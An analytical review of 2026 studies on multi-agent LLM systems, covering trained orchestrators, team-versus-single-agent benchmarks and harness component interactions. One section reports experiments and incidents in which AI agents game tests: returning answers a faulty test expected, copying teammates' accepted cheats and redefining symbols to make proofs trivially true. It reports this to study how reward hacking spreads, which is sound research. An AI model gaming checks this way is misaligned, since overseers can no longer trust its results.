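Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 to create and direct its own subagents. According to Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey, it is the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps on a task, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. The training reward has three terms:

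$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term rewards success at the task. The second rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator might otherwise never try working in parallel. The third rewards finished subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise collect reward for starting subagents that do nothing useful. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change in stages during training.

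Moonshot also measures critical steps, which count only the longest chain of work. In each stage $t$, the measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \left(s_t^{\text{main}} + \max_i s_{t,i}^{\text{sub}}\right).$$

Suppose an orchestrator takes two steps and then starts three subagents that take ten steps each. Of the 32 total steps, only 12 are critical. If one subagent instead takes 28 steps and the others take one each, the total is still 32, but 30 are critical. An orchestrator therefore gets no credit for starting extra subagents while one of them does nearly all the work. Critical steps measure how long a user waits rather than how much computation the team uses, so a single agent with a matched compute budget would be allowed 32 steps, not 12.

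SwarmBench provides an outside evaluation of K2.5 as an orchestrator. K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any of the other nine orchestrators, but some of the others saved more time by working in parallel, and its average score of 32.8 was the second lowest. The set-up differed from the one Moonshot trained it for, and the subagents were other models. Even so, the results clearly show that a model can readily create subagents without being good at dividing the work among them.

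Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained a 7B Qwen orchestrator on about 7,000 problems. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, assigns them to agents with tools, and uses the results to choose the next goal. Training returns to the same point in a run and tries different goals or plans from there. Since these continuations share the same earlier steps, those steps can't explain why one plan might succeed in three out of four continuations and another in one out of four. When ordinary complete attempts replaced this method, the average score on research tasks fell from 14.2 to 10.0.

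Every system in their comparison had access to the same tools. With GPT-5-mini doing the subtasks, they report these scores:

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReAct agent | 29.1 | 16.8 | 54.2 | 77.2 |
| Debate | 32.5 | 18.9 | 58.1 | 81.9 |
| Best untrained orchestrator | 33.5 | 19.1 | 61.5 | 82.3 |
| E3-Orch | 45.7 | 26.2 | 73.2 | 89.4 |

Debate added two to five points to the single agent, and the best untrained orchestrator added slightly more. The trained orchestrator added much more, 9 to 19 points. A small model can evidently learn to direct a stronger one. Training changed only the orchestrator, so what it learned could help GPT-5-mini only through the subtasks it set and how it used the results.

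An orchestrator trained on 7,000 problems scored 20.5% on GAIA when it directed untrained 7B Qwen agents, against 3.1% for one such agent working alone. Some of that gap might close if the single agent were trained on the same problems.

The trained team scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as many points per token as the strongest competing system, by the researchers' own measure, which counts the subagents' output and weights it by price. Part of the training reward was for cheaper decisions. Without that part, token use rose by 24 to 82% and scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Points per token can't replace a comparison at equal budgets, because a system that stops early can have a high ratio and a low score.

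### Which gains survive a matched budget?

None of the teams above were compared with a single agent that had both the same tools and the same budget. In their budget-matched experiment, Kim and colleagues did find a large gain for teams on a financial task whose parts the agents could research separately. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports another gain, but with training computation matched instead of computation at the time of use.

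Their teams have no orchestrator. Three agents bid between 0 and 1 for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. The bids also divide the reward. If $r_t$ is the reward from the environment at turn $t$ and $b_t$ is the winning bid, then

$$v_t = r_t + b_{t+1}v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{credit}_t = (1-b_t)\,v_t.$$

Suppose a task takes two turns and earns a reward of 10 at the end, and the winning bids are 0.5 for the first turn and 0.8 for the second. The agent that acts second passes back 0.8 of the reward, which is 8, and keeps 2. The agent that acts first keeps half of that 8, and the remaining 4 goes to nobody. A high bid therefore wins more turns but gives away more of the reward. To train the bidding, Xu and colleagues go back to a contested turn, let the runner-up act instead, and see which choice leads to a better outcome.

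Three small Gemma models answered research questions by sharing the work of searching, opening pages and finding passages in them. They answered 21.0% of 50 new questions correctly, compared with 9.0% for a single model trained with the same amount of computation. On a Minecraft crafting task, the team's average reward was 41.5, compared with 20.3 for the single model.

These differences are large, but the team had three times as many parameters as the single model, and its agents had to bid as well as act at every turn. A single model as large as the whole team, or one allowed several attempts, might have come closer to the team's results.

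The research agents also shared one history, so neither private evidence nor separate contexts can explain their gain. The remaining possible explanations are the separate parameters and the choice of which agent acts. That choice mattered in the crafting task. When the trained agents took turns in a fixed order, their reward fell from 41.5 to 23.8, close to that of the single model.

Xu and colleagues also tested the team in that task with bidding and acting each trained or untrained. The team scored 15.4 with neither skill trained, 21.5 with only bidding trained, 27.2 with only acting trained and 41.5 with both trained. Training both skills raised the score by 8.2 points more than the sum of the separate gains, which would be synergy between acting well and knowing when to act. But the standard error of this interaction is about 10 if the four scores are independent, so 32 test worlds are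 too few to distinguish it from zero.

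## When do extra agents get in the way of planning and tool use?

Search teams do well when each agent can look something up independently, but many tasks can't be split up this way. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams on six benchmarks, giving every system the same tools and task instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, each in all five arrangements, for a total of 260 combinations. The first version covered only 180, and the revised paper's abstract still includes some figures from that version.

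The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst types of team. On Finance-Agent, for example, +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysts' questions) | 5 | 34.9 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (hard-to-find facts) | 3 | 31.8 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
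| WorkBench (email, calendars and other office tasks) | 16 | 62.9 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 7 | 52.2 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change over all teams and benchmarks is −0.3%, but without the financial task it is about −15%.

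Independent teams, which did not vote in this study, came last on five of the six benchmarks.

### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues report that all systems had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but the step limits differed. A single agent could take 10 steps. A decentralised team had three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds, or 27 in total, and a centralised team's subagents could take up to 45.

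The teams also used more turns, which Kim and colleagues call coordination overhead. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. On the first four benchmarks, the single agent and the centralised team had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the budgets in this study as only approximately matched.

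This makes the losses more convincing than the gains. Teams did worse at crafting even though they could take more steps. Some of their gain on the financial task may come from the extra computation, and a single agent allowed 30 or 40 steps might have closed part of that gap.

Overhead grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns $T$ for $n$ agents with

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

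which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. But when they varied the size of the team from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so that limit can't be universal.

### Crafting a wall and researching a merger

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between PlanCraft and Finance-Agent with examples from their logs. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the same job among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single call to look up, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall.

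In the merger example described earlier, a single agent followed one lead after another without searching widely enough. A centralised team gave news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. The three could work without waiting for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

A task is decomposable if agents can work on its parts without one another's results. Crafting is mostly sequential, because an agent can't place the blocks before it knows the recipe. Dividing sequential steps among agents saves no time and adds a message at each handoff, which can leave out something the next agent needs.

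This is a plausible explanation, but the crafting log also shows poor planning by the orchestrator. It could have given the whole job to one subagent, which would have added a few messages. Some of the 50% loss for centralised teams on PlanCraft may therefore come from orchestrators that divide work whenever subagents are available. A better orchestrator might avoid much of that loss.

Kim and colleagues also lack an independent measure of decomposability. They give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and say that teams improve performance below about 0.40 and reduce it above that. Finance-Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so the score can't explain why one has the largest gains and the other the largest losses. SWE-bench Verified scores only 0.255, yet every type of team did worse than a single agent there. The score is also partly circular, since one of its three components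 is how much performance fell when teams did the task. A better test would be to count how many of a task's steps depend on an earlier result, before any team attempts it, and then check whether that count predicts the outcome.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression with 20 parameters that predicts a system's success rate. Two of its terms determine the threshold:

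$$\hat{P} = \dots + 0.040\,n - 0.236\,b\,n + \dots$$

Here $n$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $b$ is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Increasing $n$ by one unit changes the prediction by $0.040 - 0.236\,b$. The change is zero when $b$ is 0.17, a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Moving from one end to the other, with the second coefficient held fixed, shifts the threshold by almost one standard deviation of the single-agent scores.

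The second coefficient is uncertain too. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results count as independent, but results from the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value rises to 0.105. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor. But that term is positive, which shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, not whether teams help. Another term, which also remains significant after the correction, supports the threshold better. It implies that arrangements with more error amplification, a measure explained below, do worse where the single agent is strong.

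Kim and colleagues then tested the 45% threshold on the two benchmarks they had added, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. For each of 16 model-benchmark pairs, they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. In 15 pairs, the best team beat a single agent that scored below 45% and did worse than one that scored 45% or higher.

Choosing the best of four teams makes the half of this test below the threshold too easy to pass. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so if all five systems had a true success rate of 30% and their results were independent, the best of the four teams would still beat the single agent about 74% of the time. The best team beat the single agent in all nine pairings below the threshold, but the four teams' average score did so in only six.

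The results at or above the 45% threshold are stronger. Choosing the best team for each comparison favours the teams, yet that team still scored lower than the single agent in six of the seven pairings. So the study gives reasonable evidence that teams like these hurt performance when a single agent is already good at a task, and weaker evidence that they help when it isn't.

### Do more tools make teams worse?

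Kim and colleagues also describe a trade-off between tools and coordination, in which working as a team hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. They reason that a team splits its budget, leaving each agent too little to handle a complicated set of tools. Their evidence is a coefficient of −0.096 on the product of efficiency and the number of tools, where efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns, measured as a multiple of a single agent's turns. Single agents have an efficiency of 0.466, and teams range from 0.074 to 0.234.

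The sign of the coefficient doesn't fit this interpretation. In the regression, raising efficiency by one standard deviation changes the predicted success rate by

$$-0.011 - 0.096\,t,$$

where $t$ is the number of tools in standard deviations above the average. If tools made inefficiency more costly, efficiency would become more valuable as $t$ rose, and the coefficient on $t$ would be positive. Because it is negative, efficiency counts for less as tools increase. Taken alone, the term favours teams on tasks with many tools, since teams are the inefficient systems.

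The scores by benchmark don't show the trade-off either. On WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), decentralised teams gained 5.6%, while centralised and hybrid teams lost only 1.2%. On Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest (two), centralised teams lost 19.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that having so few tools limited the orchestrator's benefit, which is the reverse of the trade-off.

Six benchmarks are too few to settle the question, because they also differ in subject, difficulty and how easily the work divides. Correcting for similar results within a benchmark raises the p-value of the tool coefficient from 0.002 to 0.205. The first version of the study used four benchmarks and found a coefficient of −0.330, more than three times as large as with six.

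Reading causes into the regression's other coefficients is also risky. The regression has separate terms for the number of agents, overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification, and each takes one fixed value per arrangement. With only five arrangements, no regression can fully separate six such effects.

These measurements add little to the predictions. A simple statistical model with three predictors (a general index of the LLM's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents) has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.360, meaning it explains 36% of the variance in results it wasn't fitted to. The full model, which includes the measurements, reaches 0.373.

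A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus compares planning and tool use more directly. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from a strong and a weak model of the same family and swapped their roles. The teams did slightly better with the strong model as subagents, which do the searching, than as orchestrator:

| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator (%) | Strong subagents (%) |
|---|---|---|
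| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 |

Each difference is within the margin of error for 100 questions, but all three are in the same direction. Good planning doesn't seem to make up for weak searching on this benchmark.

### Newer models and a harder test

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5.2, the best team scored 48%, against 45% for the single agent. With Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 50% and 36%, and with Gemini 3 Flash 48% and 34%. The best team's advantage therefore persisted in newer models, and it was smallest where the single agent was strongest. However, the regression had predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, and they didn't do best with any. Kim and colleagues report that the regression predicts the right arrangement 87% of the time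 within the original benchmarks, but that accuracy evidently doesn't carry over automatically to new models.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026), a preregistered study, tests the threshold on a different kind of work, simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and success depends mainly on whether the company's database or the customer's phone ends up in the right state. The study compares a single agent that does everything with a team in which an orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, a database agent makes all the tool calls, and an advisor answers questions about company policy.

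The team of agents could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. The team still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. With Gemini 3 Flash, success on telecom requests fell from 91.3% with the single agent to 10.7% with the team.

Anyone who expected single agents to win every time would have predicted most of these losses. The 45% rule makes a distinctive prediction only where the single agent is weak, and there it failed:

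| | Single agent (%) | Team's gain with a token limit (points) | Team's gain without a limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0 | −22.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |

Without a limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The only clear gain for a team came when a different model played the airline customer and GPT-5 nano's team led by 10 points. Yang and Shi made many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance.

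The team's design seriously handicapped it, because the orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools it planned to use. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. The database agent refused or redirected 41% of these orders. Some orders named tools that didn't exist, and some used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share that went through from 25% to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change.

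The results are therefore poor evidence against teams in general, but they do show one way extra agents can separate planning from tool use. A single agent plans with the tool definitions in its context and reads the error message itself when a call fails, whereas the orchestrator had to plan around tools it knew only from another agent's reports. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of its average loss. The division of labour also didn't make the team noticeably more careful. The team made a wrong change to a record in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, but failed to make any required change in 268, compared with 126.

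Yang and Shi also point out a statistical trap in the threshold. Suppose a single agent gets lucky and scores five points above its true ability. Its measured score rises by five points, and the team's measured gain falls by five, though the team hasn't changed. A plot of gains against single-agent scores will therefore slope downwards even if ability makes no difference. If the true slope is $\beta$, the measured slope tends towards

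$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck.

For the 16 pairings that Kim and colleagues used to check their threshold, $\lambda$ is roughly 0.8, so luck could produce a slope of about −0.2. The actual slope, using the best team in each pairing, is about −0.47, so luck may explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on the other two companies' requests. Their slope was −0.41, but the confidence interval, from −1.51 to +0.68, is too wide to establish whether the true slope is negative.

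### How errors spread in a team

An agent that reads a teammate's message usually can't see the work behind it, so it may build on a mistake. Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53% of tasks in the first four benchmarks. On those benchmarks, independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about the same number.

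A reviewer can catch errors, but extra channels between agents can create new ones. Single agents forgot or left out earlier information in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, a difference Kim and colleagues credit to the orchestrator bringing the findings together. But hybrid teams, where subagents also message each other, had a 12.4% rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

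### When one agent's cheat becomes everyone's

Tools can introduce errors too, and a shared record can pass them to the whole team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could cheat by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

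When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code that showed whether each program had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat pass, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The record came from live teammates, so agents probably saw more cheats on problems where cheating was easier. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence raised cheating even among single agents. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

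| Agents that cheated (%) | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect is still very large, but it doesn't occur in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed. Permission matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Whether the cheat came from a teammate made less difference. All 84 agents repeated an accepted cheat when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when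 the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from having a bad example in the context, and a team provides more ways for one to get there.

Separate contexts can limit the spread of cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without exposure.

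Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% cheated when it marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

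These problems had no honest solution that passed every test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't predict how often teams cheat in ordinary work. Similar behaviour has occurred without planted cheats. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs.

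Contagion is harder to measure in such cases than in an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another group of agents, which shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without encouragement.

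## What happens when the components are switched on and off together?

Measuring a three-way interaction requires testing all eight combinations of the components. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a short block of text in the prompt. The tool block defines commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The other blocks instruct the model to plan before each action, keep a list of confirmed facts, reason under four fixed headings, and check after each result whether it is getting closer.

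The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. It answered 100 HotpotQA questions, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the reference answer, and 100 GSM8K problems, scored by the share of exact answers. Liu ran 16 of the HotpotQA combinations with ten random seeds and everything else once. These are the components' Shapley values, or average contributions:

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
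| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On GSM8K, the agent scored 0.22 with tools alone, 0.43 with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and 0.24 with all five components. Adding memory and planning therefore removed nearly all of the gain. On HotpotQA, tools alone did best, averaging 0.233 over ten seeds, compared with 0.177 for all five components. Liu reports ten-seed averages for ten combinations that add other components to tools. None scored higher than tools alone, and six scored lower by a statistically significant amount.

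The high value of tools is partly an artefact. An agent without the tool block also lacks the command for submitting an answer, so it scores close to zero even when it could solve the problem. The five Shapley values on GSM8K add up to 0.24, the full agent's score, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero. Yet Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 90% of GSM8K problems without tools in the experiment by Chen, Tang and colleagues. The best combination of components scored only 0.43, so the harness probably lowered the model's score more than any component raised it.

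The length limits could also make the components interfere with one another. The agent had four steps of at most 256 tokens each. With all five components on, it had to fit a plan, a list of facts, reasoning under four headings, a self-review and a command into perhaps 200 words. Memory is of little use over so few steps, and Liu accepts that planning and memory might do better on longer tasks.

Liu tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by replacing components with meaningless padding. The padded agents scored 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as agents without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool block as well. Keeping the tools and adding padding would have been a better control.

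### A positive three-way term in a losing combination

Liu's most interesting result concerns tools, structured reasoning and reflection on HotpotQA. These are the eight scores from the single run that covered all 32 combinations:

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tools nor structured reasoning | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.099 | 0.054 |
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.212 |
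| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.271 |

The three-way Harsanyi dividend is

$$0.271 - 0.217 - 0.212 - 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 - 0.047 = +0.174,$$

which Liu, working from unrounded scores, gives as +0.175. Put another way, the interaction between tools and structured reasoning is −0.119 without reflection and +0.055 with it.

The three components together score 0.271, below the 0.284 for tools alone, so the three-way term is weaker evidence of mutual reinforcement than it seems. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowers the score by 0.067 and adding reflection lowers it by 0.072, but adding both lowers it by only 0.013. Most of the three-way term comes from these two harmful additions doing less harm together than separately, the same kind of synergy as in the invented agent X.

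The term is also fragile, since its 95% confidence interval runs from +0.004, just above zero, to +0.352. Liu, who calls the finding exploratory, singled out the term as the largest interaction in the data. Five components form ten possible trios, and the largest effect among them will tend to be overstated by chance.

The ten-seed averages support that caution. Tools alone score 0.233, tools with structured reasoning 0.215, tools with reflection 0.193, and all three together 0.220. If the two separate losses added up, all three together would score 0.175, so the actual score is 0.045 higher. In the single run, that gap was 0.126. If the scores without tools stayed the same, the three-way term drops to about +0.09. The three-way term is close to zero on GSM8K and −0.054 for Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA.

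### Why the additive model fits better

Liu also fitted two regressions to the 32 HotpotQA scores. The additive model gives each component a fixed effect, and the pairwise model adds a term for every pair of components. Liu tested both by leaving out each score in turn and predicting it from the rest. The additive model explained 87% of the variance in this test, and the pairwise model explained 75%. Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that developers can judge each component on its own.

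I don't think the regressions support that advice. By my calculation from Liu's full table, tool access alone explains 86% of the variance in the scores. In the additive model, all the other components together explain about 5 percentage points more, so its good fit tells us very little about how those components affect one another. The model with pairwise interactions has 16 parameters for 32 noisy scores, so it would predict badly even if some of the interactions were real.

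In Liu's own example of a sign change, however, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.07 when the agent has only tools but raises it by 0.094 when the agent also has planning and reflection. This example is also weakly supported, because the gain depends on the four-component agent's score of 0.254 in a single run, and that agent averages 0.170 over ten seeds.

Liu's own results also contradict the paper's warning that, on GSM8K, adding components one at a time would stop at tools because every single addition lowers the score. Tools with reflection scored 0.33, well above tools alone. Adding structured reasoning then raised the score to 0.43, and adding memory as well gave 0.42, so this procedure would apparently have found the best combination.

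Liu also tested two reworded versions of the prompts. Tools alone beat all five components together in every version, by 3 to 20%, but the ranking of the combinations changed a lot, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49. A negative value for planning may therefore be due to how the planning paragraph was worded. The experiment measures how instructions compete for a small model's attention more than it measures abilities. Switching off structured reasoning removes four headings from the prompt, but the model can still reason. A model trained to reason and call tools has both abilities whatever the prompt contains.

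### Stronger models, different interactions

Interactions also change with the model. These HotpotQA scores show how three of the set-ups performed when Liu moved to other models, except for the last row, which comes from a separate test of eight combinations. All the scores come from single runs.

| Model | Tools | Tools and reflection | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.161 |
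| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | – | 0.398 |

Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowers its score by 0.072 at 8B but raises it by 0.072 at 70B. The interaction between tools and reflection rises from −0.075 to +0.094. At 70B, reflection slightly lowers the score of an agent without tools, from 0.101 to 0.079. The sign of reflection's effect therefore depends on whether the agent has tools, and no rescaling of the score can undo that. Together with the gain over tools alone, this sign change is better evidence of useful synergy than the three-way term.

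The evidence for the reversal is still a single run of a compressed version of the 70B model. For the 8B model, the score with tools alone had a standard deviation of 0.039 across seeds, and the loss from reflection shrank from 0.072 to 0.040 when Liu averaged over ten seeds. The reversal is plausible, since a model needs some ability to judge its own search results before a reminder to judge them can help, but I would want to see it repeated.

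Claude Haiku 4.5 shows neither interference nor synergy. Four extra components changed its score by 0.002. Liu suggests that a stronger model copes better with redundant instructions. It may also need less help. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs scored higher than the model did without a harness, by 0.275 on average. According to the study, stronger models leave fewer errors to correct, and a harness can then break behaviour that was already right. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to hurt performance where a single agent already does well.

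A strong model doesn't make overlapping tools complementary, though. Zhang and colleagues' Lean experiment used GPT-5.2, and the interaction between its two overlapping tools, compiler feedback and search, was negative in all four branches of mathematics, from −5.5 points in complex analysis to −13.5 in algebra.

Improving one part of an agent may also do nothing while the other parts are weak. Yang and colleagues started with Llama3-8B in every module, then replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some of them. When Claude did only the planning, success on algebra problems fell from 21.6% to 18.4%, or eight fewer problems solved. Success was 63.2% when Claude also chose the actions, and 78.0% when it did the reasoning as well. Which module matters most depends on the task. On mathematics, action had by far the largest Shapley value (0.442, against 0.131 for reasoning), while on operating-system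 tasks the values were 0.458 for reasoning and 0.071 for action.

*Harness^2* (2026) reports the opposite of Liu's main result. An automatic procedure improved a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the average score from 72.4 to 80.8, and the complete version beat every version with a part removed. Removing the changes to the prompts lowered the average by 1.5 points, removing reusable instructions known as skills lowered it by 5.3, and removing scripts lowered it by 3.7.

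These removals can't isolate a three-way term, but they do contain some information about interactions. Removing a component also removes every interaction it takes part in. The three losses together therefore count each pair's interaction twice and the three-way term three times, while the total gain counts each of them once. If $L_i$ is the loss from removing component $i$, then

$$L_A + L_B + L_C - \bigl[f(ABC) - f(\text{none})\bigr] = D(AB) + D(AC) + D(BC) + 2D(ABC).$$

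For *Harness^2*, the losses add up to 10.5 points and the total gain is 8.4, assuming that an agent without any of the three parts would match the original harness. The difference of +2.1 points is a small net synergy. The procedure developed the parts together, so it could fit them to one another, whereas Liu wrote each block separately by hand. This and the stronger model may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

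### Messages, notes and reasoning in a survival world

Liu's agents all worked alone, whereas Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) studied teams in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Their benchmark, ALEM, puts three agents in a randomly generated world with nine levels, where they gather materials, craft equipment, trade and fight monsters for up to 10,000 steps. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others require one agent to finish what another started, and the Hard setting gives them three to six steps to do so.

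Each agent reads the rules, a description of its surroundings and its last eight observations and actions. It can reason, send its teammates a message of up to 400 characters, and keep private notes of up to 1,000 characters. ALEM scores base tasks and coordination tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward.

Teams of three identical models did badly on Hard, where the 13 models averaged 6.2% of the total reward. GPT-5.4 earned the second-highest share of the base reward, 11.8%, but only 4.2% of the coordination reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the base reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward, and the much smaller Gemma-4-26B earned 5.9% and 9.5%. GPT-5.4's agents did help one another by trading, which they did 48.9 times against 29.3 for Gemini's, but they revived fallen teammates only half as often as Gemini's did.

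Tessera and colleagues conclude that competence at individual tasks doesn't guarantee coordination. The results support this, but GPT-5.4's agents earned their 11.8% in a team, so it isn't a solo score. The only solo comparison uses Gemma-4-31B. Working alone, it earned 12.8% of the base reward, compared with 11.4% with two teammates, 10.1% once each agent had a speciality, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Having teammates made the ordinary tasks harder for this model, although the confidence intervals of neighbouring steps overlap, so only the overall decline is reasonably clear.

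Tessera and colleagues removed messages, notes and reasoning one at a time on Hard to see what each contributes. They could turn Gemma's reasoning off completely, but could only reduce Gemini's to its lowest setting.

| | Gemini, coordination (%) | Gemini, base (%) | Gemma-4-31B, coordination (%) | Gemma-4-31B, base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
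| No notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Less or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

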